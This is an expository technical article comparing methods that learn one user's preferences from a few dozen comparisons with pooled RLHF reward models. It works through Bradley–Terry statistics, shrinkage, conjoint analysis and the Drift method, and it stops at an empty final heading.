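# Learning one user's preferences from a few dozen examples, compared with RLHF reward modelling

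## Reward models, preference pairs and whose examples are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained to predict text. To turn them into assistants, developers train them further on people's judgements of their answers, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually pools the judgements of many people and fits one standard of quality to all of them. Personalised preference learning instead estimates what one user prefers from examples that user supplied. Several research groups now have methods that ask a user for between 5 and 100 examples, and some report better results than RLHF. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) claims to beat "RLHF baselines" with 50–100 examples where RLHF needs thousands. How surprising that is depends on how RLHF uses its examples and on whose examples are counted.

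### How RLHF uses comparisons

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used such pairs at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Hired labellers compared two summaries of the same post. The researchers then used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single score for a post and a summary. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to write summaries that scored highly.

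The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The difference in reward therefore reflects how consistent the choices are. If a person picks the shorter of two answers six times in ten, its fitted reward is higher by about 0.4. If the person picks it every time, the fitted difference grows without limit.

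Training a reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair contributes

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

and the training procedure lowers the average over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 2 costs 0.13, while the same lead in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The loss has no term for who made the choice. Suppose half the labellers like long summaries, the other half like short ones, and the model cannot tell them apart. The best it can do is to ignore length, which suits nobody in particular. Personalisation is an attempt to recover what this averaging throws away.

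A language model that maximises the learned reward alone can drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where a high score means little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

R = r(prompt, response) − β · log(p_new(response) / p_original(response))

Here p_new and p_original are the probabilities that the adjusted and the original language model assign to the response, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the original model. The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty also discourages the model from producing only one kind of output. Kim and colleagues build their method on the exact solution to this problem. The solution multiplies the original model's probability for each response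 by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so the reward only reweights responses that the original model could already have written.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with a simple classification loss and no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this works because one can write the reward in terms of the ratio between the new and the original model's probabilities, which builds the KL penalty into the loss.

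### How many comparisons a pooled model gets

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write that a reward model usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used only the Bradley–Terry loss to train a family of reward models on 26 million pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million.

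People judged only a small share of the 26 million pairs. In the first stage, which gathered roughly a million pairs, people verified some labels and language models supplied others after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. In the much larger second stage, language models and an earlier reward model did all the filtering and labelling. Even the human part is more than a single user could provide. In PRISM, a dataset on which much of this research relies, participants spent 70 minutes on average and produced roughly 20 usable comparisons each. At that pace, one person would need nearly sixty hours to make a thousand comparisons, although this overstates the time somewhat because the 70 minutes included a survey and the writing of prompts. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) call it impractical to gather feedback on this scale from one user, and Shenfeld and colleagues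 add the expense of training and maintaining a separate language model for everyone.

### Three budgets

A method that needs few examples from a new user has to get the rest of its information from other users' comparisons, used to train the shared parts of the system, or from the underlying language model's earlier training. A headline figure of 10 or 50 examples normally covers only the new user's comparisons.

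Shenfeld and colleagues' method, for example, needs only about 10 answers from a new user, but it must first learn a set of reward functions from other people's labelled pairs. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design and reports enough detail to count the examples from both the new user and other people. It represents each user's reward as a weighted mix of reward functions that all users share (a basis), so it only has to learn the weights for a new user. In a test on Reddit summaries, the new user supplied 50 comparisons, and another 20 users had supplied 100 or 150 each to build the basis. The method also relied on a reward model that other researchers had already trained.

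| What one counts | Drift, Kim and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Pooled model in the LoRe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the new user | 50–100 | 50 | 0 |
| Comparisons from other users in the dataset | 0 | 2,000–3,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Models trained beforehand | a language model | a reward model | the same reward model |

LoRe needs 50 comparisons if we count only the new user's, whereas a conventional reward model needs thousands. If we count everyone's, LoRe used slightly more data than the pooled model it was compared with. The design is still sensible, because the shared part is built only once and can then serve any number of new users. It saves each new user effort but does not reduce the total amount of preference data.

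Drift does not directly use other users' comparisons, so its count of 50 examples is more literal. It relies instead on what a language model learned in training, which is hard to measure in the same units. That training may also include other people's preferences, because RLHF is now a standard stage in making chat models, and a method that starts from a finished chat model inherits the judgements of whoever labelled that model's data.

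### Three rivals with one name

Researchers also use "RLHF baseline" for quite different opponents.

One baseline is a reward model trained only on this user's few preference examples. Kim and colleagues start from language models with one or two billion parameters and train them on 10 to 500 comparisons from the same user Drift is modelling. Fifty labels do little to stop such a model from fitting accidents of wording. Beating it is evidence that the competing method made useful assumptions in advance, but not that 50 examples match thousands, because no method in the comparison had thousands.

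A much stronger baseline is a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons from the same user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this an individual reward model and note that in theory it gives the best possible personalisation if the user has supplied enough data. Hardly any real user has supplied that much. Kim and colleagues could build one only for simulated users, which are language models instructed to judge as a described person would, with an average of 7,645 labelled examples per persona. They use this "Gold RM" as an upper bound and to score other methods' output, and do not claim to beat it.

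Another baseline is the pooled reward model, which is trained on other people's preferences and applied unchanged to the new user. It appears in papers as "BT", "global" or "vanilla". It needs no data from the new user and is what a company would deploy without personalisation, so it is the most important comparison for judging whether the user's 50 answers were worth collecting.

Pooled models also differ in strength. In Bose and colleagues' Reddit test, the pooled model correctly predicted 60.0% of a new user's choices when each of the 20 earlier users contributed 100 comparisons (2,000 in total), and 64.3% when each contributed 150 (3,000 in total). LoRe went from 66.2% to 66.7%, so its lead shrank from about six points to a little over two. Two settings are too few to extrapolate from with confidence, but a lead over a pooled model trained on a few thousand pairs may not hold against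 one trained on far more. But volume alone is not enough. The existing reward model underneath both systems, used without modification, predicted only 57.3% of the same users' choices correctly, presumably because its training had little to do with how these labellers judged summaries.

### PRISM and Reddit TL;DR

Studies in this area repeatedly use two datasets of real human judgements. PRISM covers many people with few comparisons each, while Reddit TL;DR covers few people with thousands of comparisons each.

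For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 and had them converse with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts for conversations on any subject they liked, on a topic tied to their values, or on an issue that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation then continued with the participant's favourite model, which gave two answers at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to judge personalised models for *PRISM-X* by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026).

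PRISM therefore contains ratings, which researchers have to convert into preference pairs. Four rated answers yield up to six pairs, or three if researchers only compare the favourite with each of the others. Comparisons from later turns are harder, since both answers come from the same model and their scores are closer together. The number of pairs per person depends on how researchers do the conversion. Kim and colleagues get 19.5, whereas Bose and colleagues, who seem to take one pair per conversation, had fewer than four for training. Either way, a test with 50 examples per person excludes nearly everybody, and Kim and colleagues ran theirs on six participants who had more than 50 pairs each. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair of answers. This makes it hard to separate a difference in taste from a difference in what they asked about.

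Reddit TL;DR is the set of summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected (Reddit users mark a summary with "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read"). Bose and colleagues found 40 labellers in the dataset who had each made at least 50 comparisons, with an average of about 4,000. That comes to about 160,000 comparisons, well over the 64,832 in the original release, probably because the public files also include comparisons made for evaluation. With so many comparisons per person, researchers can fit a model to 50 of them and still test it on thousands.

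This dataset is an odd choice for studying individual taste, though, because Stiennon and colleagues wanted labellers who shared their own idea of a good summary. They gave detailed instructions, showed trainees which summary they had chosen themselves and why, kept those who agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the lowest performers. On one subset, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Most pairs got a single label. Dong and colleagues found that each of the five most active labellers sided with the majority more than 80% of the time, so a personal model has little individual variation to learn from them.

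Perhaps for that reason, some studies keep the posts and summaries but replace the labellers' judgements with constructed style preferences. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, use what they call "binary stylistic preferences", with 2,097 pairs from each of 10 training users and 100 from each of 31 new ones. The best method in their test ranked 87% of the pairs correctly. Bose and colleagues' best result on the labellers' real choices was about 67%. The two scores are not comparable, although both experiments are called TL;DR.

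### Pairwise accuracy, and seen and unseen users

These percentages are pairwise accuracies. The researcher sets aside some of a user's comparisons, lets the reward model score both responses in each, and counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score:

accuracy = (pairs with r(preferred) > r(rejected)) / (all held-out pairs)

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a perfect score is unrealistic because people do not always choose the same way twice. As a rough yardstick, an eight-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues, trained on their 26 million pairs, scored 70.6 on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real people's choices. The gap between a useless reward model and a very good one may therefore be only about twenty points, so a gain of three or four points is a fair part of it. Accuracy ignores margins, so a lead of 0.01 in reward counts as much as a lead of 5. It is also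 coarse for any one person with little data. New PRISM users in Rezk and colleagues' study had an average of 14.5 comparisons for both learning and testing. If seven are used for testing, each changes that user's accuracy by about 14 points, so only averages over many users are informative.

It also matters whether the user's comparisons were in the training data. A seen user contributed comparisons to the shared training and is tested on new pairs. An unseen user contributed none, so the method has only a few support examples from that person, which the researchers keep apart from the test pairs. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) insist on reporting the two separately. Their method, which places users among a few learned prototypes, beat the pooled model only on seen users when Bose and colleagues ran it on PRISM. It reached 70.8% on seen users, against the pooled model's 64.0%.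 On unseen users it reached 59.0%, against 61.0% for the pooled model, which had no training data from them either.

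## What fifty comparisons can and cannot determine

A few dozen choices give researchers limited information about a person, and whether it is enough depends on how many quantities they try to estimate. Suppose a user named Ines compares fifty pairs of answers. She likes short, informal answers with plenty of examples, but one time in four she picks the answer that suits her taste less, perhaps because she is skimming.

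### How much Ines's choices reveal

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. Inconsistency lowers this. If Ines follows her own taste with probability p, the most that one choice can carry, in bits, is

information = 1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.75 this comes to 0.19 bits, so her fifty choices carry about 9.4 bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 9.4 bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about 700. The total depends heavily on how consistently she follows her taste. Fifty choices would carry up to 27 bits if she followed it 90% of the time, but only 1.5 bits at 60%. These figures also assume well-chosen questions. If nearly everyone prefers answer A, we learn little about Ines from her choosing it.

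Suppose a method describes answers by seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour, and gives Ines a weight for each. Learning only whether she wants more or less of each attribute means picking one of 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which takes seven bits. Her fifty choices could in principle provide those seven bits and a little information about how strongly she feels.

Suppose the method instead uses an embedding, which is a language model's representation of a text as a list of numbers. In many models with about eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. If we assume every combination of tastes is equally likely in advance, learning the direction of 4,096 weights takes 4,096 bits, or at least 21,700 of Ines's comparisons. A method that starts with information about which tastes tend to go together needs fewer bits.

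### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates ranks a pair by applying the same weights to the difference between the two embeddings. Fifty comparisons give fifty difference vectors. If the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and none of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights will rank all fifty pairs correctly, because fifty independent linear equations in 4,096 unknowns have infinitely many solutions. Such weights would exist even if Ines had tossed a coin for every answer, so a training accuracy of 100% is not evidence that the model has learned anything about her.

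With seven attributes, a perfect fit would be strong evidence of a real pattern in the answers, because the chance that seven weights can reproduce fifty coin tosses is about 1 in 35 million by a standard counting formula. Seven weights could not fit all of Ines's answers either, since a quarter of those go against her taste.

A perfect fit also makes the Bradley–Terry weights grow until something stops them, such as a penalty on large weights or an early end to training. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from zero, adjusts the weights only along the fifty directions in the data and learns nothing about the other 4,046. If embeddings varied equally in all directions, even the best weights limited to those fifty directions would agree with Ines's taste on fewer than 54% of new pairs, even if she had made no mistakes in her answers. A similar rough calculation for the seven attributes, which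 allows for mistakes, gives a little over 80%.

Real embeddings are easier to learn from than this, because their variation is concentrated in far fewer directions, and some of those probably correspond to things people care about. But with 4,096 free weights, the outcome still depends largely on the starting point and the training procedure.

Seven weights are not easy to pin down either. Suppose we scale each attribute so that the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the attributes are uncorrelated. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison then contributes p(1 − p)x² of Fisher information about a weight, where x is the difference in that attribute and p is now the chance of choosing one particular answer of the pair. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, n comparisons contribute at most about n/4. The Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on the precision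 of unbiased estimates, then gives

standard error ≥ 2/√n

The standard error of an estimated weight is 0.28 after fifty comparisons and 0.06 after a thousand. If Ines's true weight for informality is 0.5, an answer that is one standard deviation more informal, and otherwise equal, wins 62% of the time. After fifty comparisons, her estimated weight could easily fall anywhere from 0, which means indifference, to 1, which means she prefers the more informal answer 73% of the time. After a thousand, the range is roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

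Well-chosen questions can reduce the number of comparisons needed, because pairs that differ more in the attributes under study give more information. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) prove that the error of a regularised estimate shrinks as the Fisher information grows, and they choose questions that maximise this information. In their image generation tests, including some with a language model in place of the user, this method needed fewer questions than random selection.

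### When the average is the better guess

A developer who has no data from Ines can still give her the average user's weights. Whether her own answers improve on that depends on how much people differ. Call the standard deviation of a weight across users τ. Using the average for everyone then costs an expected squared error of τ² per weight, while using only a person's own answers costs about 4/n. Personal data wins once

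n > 4/τ²

With τ = 0.5, that takes 16 comparisons. With τ = 0.2, where people are much more alike, it takes 100, so someone who has supplied fifty is better off with the average.

There is no need to choose one or the other. If tastes follow a normal distribution across users, the best estimate is a weighted mix of the two, with a weight of

τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

on the user's own data and the rest on the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each personal estimate towards the average. With τ = 0.5, Ines's own answers get a weight of 0.24 after five comparisons and 0.76 after fifty. The table gives the expected squared error per weight for each approach.

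| Comparisons | Own data alone | Average alone, τ = 0.5 | Mix, τ = 0.5 | Average alone, τ = 0.2 | Mix, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

The mix beats both of its components in every row, but the benefit of asking Ines depends on τ. Her fifty answers remove three quarters of the error when τ is 0.5 and only a third when it is 0.2. How much users disagree therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method.

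*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about the same choice. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train a model together while keeping their data to themselves. The paper shows that, for smooth, strongly convex losses, a standard method for training one shared model is minimax optimal when disagreement is below a certain threshold, meaning that no method has a better worst case. Above the threshold, purely local training is optimal. Mixing the two can still help, because optimality results of this kind usually ignore constant factors. In the simple setting above, mixing can at most halve the error of the better option, but a gain of that size is still worth having with only fifty comparisons.

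The arithmetic leaves out several things, most of which make personal data less useful than it suggests. The 4/n figure is a lower limit. Ines has clear preferences in many pairs, so p(1 − p) averages about 0.17 and the variance of each estimated weight is nearer 6/n, which moves the crossover for τ = 0.5 from 16 comparisons to 24. Correlated attributes have a larger effect. If long answers also tend to be detailed, with a correlation of 0.9, fifty comparisons separate a taste for length from a taste for detail about as well as ten would if the two were uncorrelated. Five comparisons cannot determine seven weights without using the average, so the 0.800 in the first row is optimistic. The formulas also assume that the developer knows the average and τ exactly, and that a user's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt.

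Shrinkage is best on average across users, but unusual users, who would gain most from personalisation, have to answer the most questions before they get it. Suppose Ines's weight for humour is 1.0 below the average, which is two standard deviations when τ is 0.5. Her estimate will typically still be 0.76 too high after five comparisons and 0.24 too high after fifty.

### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers worked on this problem decades before anyone personalised a chatbot. In conjoint analysis, people choose between hypothetical products, and the analyst estimates each feature's part-worth, which is how much a given person values it. Allenby and Rossi write in *Hierarchical Bayes Model* that respondents often tire after 15 to 20 answers, so analysts have little data on each person.

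In a telephone survey about credit cards, 946 bank customers each made between 13 and 17 paired comparisons, 14,799 in all. The cards in each pair differed in just two features. The model had 14 part-worths, and no respondent compared cards on every feature, so the analysts could not have estimated all of one person's part-worths from that person's answers alone.

Hierarchical Bayes made this possible with a two-level model. At the lower level, each person chooses according to their own part-worths, by the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options. At the upper level, the part-worths follow a normal distribution across the population. The analyst estimates both levels together, which produces a more elaborate form of the shrinkage above. The estimates also include which tastes go together. For instance, people who especially valued a low annual fee minded less if the bank was in another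 state.

The average penalty for an out-of-state bank was 3.8 on the model's scale, but its standard deviation across people was about 4.0, even after allowing for age, income and gender, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's preferences. But for one respondent picked at random, Allenby and Rossi could tell that the person disliked out-of-state banks but could say little about the person's preferences on annual fees or rebates. They warn that treating such individual estimates as exact leads to overconfident predictions.

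Researchers have tested how much a few answers reveal about a person's preferences by removing the rest. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, deleted responses at random and could still estimate each person's part-worths (the values they place on particular features), even with too few answers per person for ordinary regression. Johnson (2000), in *Understanding HB*, reports a study of 352 people choosing between televisions, five at a time. The model predicted 66.0% of held-out choices when fitted to 18 choices per person, 60.2% with 9, 55.6% with 6 and 51.8% with 4. Guessing would give 20%. Some of the accuracy with 4 choices must come from features that almost everyone wants, but Johnson gives no score for a model fitted to everyone's pooled answers, which would help show how much. A choice among five also carries up to 2.3 bits of information,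 compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between two.

Individual estimates did not always beat the average. Orme and Williams (2016), in *What Are the Optimal HB Priors Settings for CBC and MaxDiff Studies?*, report that Pinnell and Fridley compared the two on nine data sets in 2001 and found that the pooled model predicted individuals' choices better on four. Orme later reanalysed two of those four and reversed the result by setting the software to expect less variation between people. The original τ² had been too high, so the model had given each person's answers too much weight. Orme and Williams then found that the best setting ranged from 0.1 to 1.65 across about 50 commercial data sets, and that the software's default was not optimal for any of them. A personalised model can therefore predict worse than a pooled one because of one badly chosen setting, even when people do differ.

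Employees of Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint programs, wrote that work, but independent studies reached similar conclusions. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) found that traditional models fitted to one person at a time overfit. *Analyzing the capabilities of the HB logit model for choice-based conjoint analysis* (Hein, Kurz and Steiner, 2020) used simulations and found hierarchical Bayes robust in simple studies. In complex studies with many part-worths and little data per person, the method began to break down when more than one factor, such as the number of attributes or questions, was extreme.

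### What other users have to supply

Conjoint analysts choose the features before surveying anyone. Many methods for language models, including LoRe, instead learn shared dimensions from earlier users. Several theorems describe the drawbacks of this approach and which users they affect.

*PAL* describes each user's ideal answer as a mix of K prototypes in an embedding of D dimensions. Its theorems assume a linear map from the embedding to the space in which the method measures distances, and pairs of items drawn at random from a sphere. For a seen user, the number of comparisons each person must supply grows with K, provided that there are at least on the order of D² users to share the cost of learning the common parts. Without prototypes it grows with D. For an unseen user, the excess error is at most of the order of

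√((D² + D·K²)/N) + √(K/m)

where N is the number of earlier users and m is the number of comparisons each person makes. Ines's answers reduce only √(K/m), which is small if there are few prototypes. She cannot make up for a shortage of earlier users by answering more questions.

Taken literally, the bound requires a great many earlier users, since D² is about 17 million with 4,096 dimensions. But the theorem only gives a sufficient number, and *PAL*'s own experiments worked with far fewer people, so the bound is more useful for showing how data requirements grow than for estimating how much data is needed. One of these experiments used Reddit summaries with constructed preferences, where most users preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter. Ten comparisons per new user were enough to rank 91.6% of pairs correctly, close to the 92.8% for seen users. However, users in this test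 differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries, which is easy to learn from ten consistent answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, allow more complicated reward models. They use low-rank adaptation, a common way to adjust a large model cheaply by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large one. Everyone shares one of the thin matrices and each user has their own version of the other. If the large matrix is d₁ by d₂ and the thin ones have rank k, then the comparisons needed from each of N users grow roughly with

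k·d₁/N + k·d₂

instead of d₁·d₂ for separate full models. The theorem assumes smooth, bounded reward functions and enough data for sample averages to be reliable, and it covers only users who took part in the shared training. Sharing makes the k·d₁ part cheap, but the personal part can remain large. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, each user still has 32,768 numbers of their own, which fifty comparisons cannot determine. In the simpler design where users differ only in how they weight k shared features, d₂ is 1 and the personal cost falls to k.

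The bound also includes an error that no amount of data removes for users whose tastes do not fit the shared matrix. *PAL* has the same weakness with users who fall outside the range of mixtures its prototypes can form. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney and colleagues, 2022), whose method is unrelated to PAL, addresses this by giving each user a few extra weights outside the shared dimensions. Its theorem requires on the order of s or r³ examples per user, whichever is larger, where s is the number of extra weights and r the number of shared dimensions. For r = 7, r³ is already 343, and the theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and numerical answers, which are more informative than choices between pairs.

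Earlier users must also differ in the right ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies models with shared features and personal weights, and proves that a simple learner's total losses stay bounded only if users' weights together cover every direction that could change which answer is best. Otherwise, total losses grow logarithmically for any learner in a broad class. The proof assumes a fixed set of users and a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next best. In practice, if no earlier user cared about humour, the shared features may not include it, and Ines's fifty answers cannot add it.

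Both results favour a population whose users differ a lot along a few dimensions and very little otherwise, even though Liu and colleagues seem to conclude that greater similarity between users helps. The quantity in their bound is large only when users vary substantially along all k shared directions, and a separate penalty grows with variation outside those directions.

### Fifty test pairs are also few

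The same limits apply to checking whether a personal model works. If a model ranks 65% of Ines's pairs correctly in the long run, its score on fifty test pairs has a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, so a score anywhere from 52% to 78% would be unremarkable. Testing a personal and a pooled model on the same pairs helps less than one might hope. If the two disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about 6 points, and it would take around 500 test pairs to make a four-point gain stand out at two standard errors.

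Scores for individual users can therefore differ widely even when the model is equally accurate for all of them. If its true accuracy is 65% for each of a hundred users, the lowest score on fifty pairs will typically be around 48% and the highest around 82%. A researcher who picks out the users that personalisation seems to have helped most will find some with apparent gains even if it helped nobody.

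Averaging over users reduces the noise, but having few users limits how much. Kim and colleagues' PRISM test had six participants, and even with fifty test pairs from each, the average would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. That error covers only the noise in these six people's scores, not the difference that might come from testing six other people with different tastes.

Anyone with only fifty comparisons also has to split them between learning and testing. Using half for learning raises the smallest possible standard error of each weight from 0.28 to 0.40, and testing on the other half leaves an error of nearly 10 points on the score. That is too little data to tune a method for Ines alone. Orme and Williams faced the same shortage and tuned for the whole population instead. They held out one or two answers per person, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with new samples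 of respondents until they had about 30,000 predictions for each setting. That was enough to choose one value of τ² for everyone in a data set, but not to show whether the model was right about any particular respondent.

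## Drift: weighing prompted attributes with fifty examples

Fifty comparisons can give rough estimates of a handful of weights, but a developer first has to choose the attributes and measure them in every answer. This was easy in the credit card survey because each card had a stated fee, whereas a chatbot's answer has no stated score for humour or formality. Drift, a method by Kim and colleagues, gets these scores by prompting a small language model. Drift then estimates one user's weights from that user's comparisons and uses them to steer a larger model as it writes, without changing its parameters.

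Weighted sums of prompted attributes predate Drift. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate answers on 13 attributes, such as readability and factuality, and combined the ratings into one reward. They fitted a single set of weights to thousands of pooled comparisons, whereas Drift fits a separate set to each user.

### Scoring an answer with two prompts

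A language model gives any text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These probabilities depend on the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Drift takes a model with one or two billion parameters and computes the probability of an existing answer twice. The plain prompt is "You are an AI assistant." The other prompt names an attribute, as in "You are a humorous AI assistant." The attribute's reward is the difference in log-probability:

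r(humorous) = log P(answer | question, humorous prompt) − log P(answer | question, plain prompt)

A reward of 2 means the answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under the humorous prompt as under the plain one. At this stage, the small model only scores existing answers.

Kim and colleagues wrote 41 attribute prompts. Some concern style (formal, concise, humorous, fond of proverbs or internet slang), and others concern expertise (engineering, computer science, sociology) or values (utilitarian, collectivist, eco-friendly). None mentions accuracy or helpfulness. Adding an attribute requires writing one more sentence, whereas training a scorer for it would require a whole labelled dataset.

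Drift's weak point is its reliance on a very small model to respond sensibly to a prompt such as "You are a meritocratic AI assistant." Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this thoroughly and that the prompts may fail to capture some attributes. They expect unreliable attributes to drop out because Drift uses only the attributes with the largest weights when it generates text. That is reasonable with plenty of comparisons, but with only fifty, a meaningless attribute can get a large weight by luck.

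### Turning rewards into weights

For each comparison, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's rewards from the preferred answer's. Here are three invented comparisons by Ines, with three attributes instead of 41.

| Comparison | Concise | Formal | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.92 | −0.38 | 0 |

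On average, the answers she preferred were more concise and less formal than the ones she rejected. If g is the row of averages and p the row of weights, Drift chooses p to

maximise g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + … + g₄₁p₄₁, subject to p₁² + p₂² + … + p₄₁² = 1

Without the constraint, one could raise the total forever by multiplying every weight. With it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer. The sum can never exceed the length of g times the length of p, and it reaches that limit only when p points in the same direction as g. Since p has length 1, the solution is

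p = g / ‖g‖

In the example, the length of g is √(1.2² + 0.5² + 0²) = 1.3, and dividing g by it gives weights of 0.92, −0.38 and 0. Solving the problem, which Kim and colleagues call a quadratic program, takes only an average and a division. Summing the differences instead of averaging them gives the same weights.

Drift derives its objective from the Bradley–Terry model by dropping the logistic function and maximising the difference in reward itself. The two objectives are equivalent for one pair but not for fifty, because Bradley–Terry training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities, and widening an already wide margin adds almost nothing to that sum. In Drift's total, one pair with a difference of 12 counts as much as twelve pairs with a difference of 1.

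The two methods are still close relatives. Each step of Bradley–Terry training by gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of

Σ (1 − Pⱼ) · dⱼ

where dⱼ is the difference vector of pair j and Pⱼ is the probability that the current weights give to the user's actual choice. If training starts from zero, every Pⱼ is one half, and the first step follows the summed difference vector exactly. Drift therefore amounts to Bradley–Terry training that stops after one step and rescales the result. A very heavy penalty on large weights leads to the same direction.

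### Why the weights are stable

Stopping this early makes sense when there are nearly as many weights as comparisons. Forty-one weights can reproduce fifty coin tosses in all but about one case in a million, by the counting formula used earlier for seven weights. Logistic regression without a penalty would therefore almost always fit Ines's answers perfectly, including her mistakes. Drift cannot fit them this way. Each entry of g is an average of fifty numbers, so one careless choice has limited influence, and adding another attribute leaves the other averages unchanged.

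The naive Bayes classifier, which also treats attributes as if they were unrelated, involves a similar trade-off. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) summarises two results about it. Bickel and Levina showed in 2004 that, with many attributes, naive Bayes can beat a standard method that tries to estimate all the correlations. Fan and Fan showed in 2008 that naive Bayes can do no better than guessing if it uses too many uninformative attributes, because the small errors in their weights add up. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* offers another explanation of why rules that ignore correlations work. It derives them as limiting cases of Bayesian regression with a very strong prior, so ignoring correlations is itself an assumption made before seeing any data.

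A rough calculation shows how much the errors matter for Drift. It assumes uncorrelated attributes on equal scales, normally distributed differences, and a user whose choices we could predict only 75% of the time even with perfect weights. The table gives the approximate accuracy on new pairs when the method averages over 41 attributes, and when it averages over seven that happen to include everything the user cares about.

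| Comparisons | 41 attributes | The right 7 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 66% |
| 50 | 66% | 72% |
| 100 | 69% | 73% |
| 500 | 73% | 75% |

Even with 41 attributes, Drift does much better than guessing after fifty comparisons. A short list of the right attributes would work better still, but it is hard to find. There are about 22 million ways to pick seven attributes from 41, and 128 ways to assign positive or negative signs to each set. Identifying the right combination therefore takes about 31 bits of information, but Ines's fifty choices provide only about nine.

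Mathematicians have studied a similar problem called one-bit compressed sensing. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) proves that when only s of n weights matter, a simple convex program can estimate them from a number of yes-or-no answers that grows with s·log(n/s). This holds even if random errors flip nearly half the answers. The number of answers needed therefore rises slowly as the list of candidate attributes grows, which supports Kim and colleagues' advice to start from a long list. The theorem does not cover the simpler rule of keeping the seven largest averages.

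### What the averages leave out

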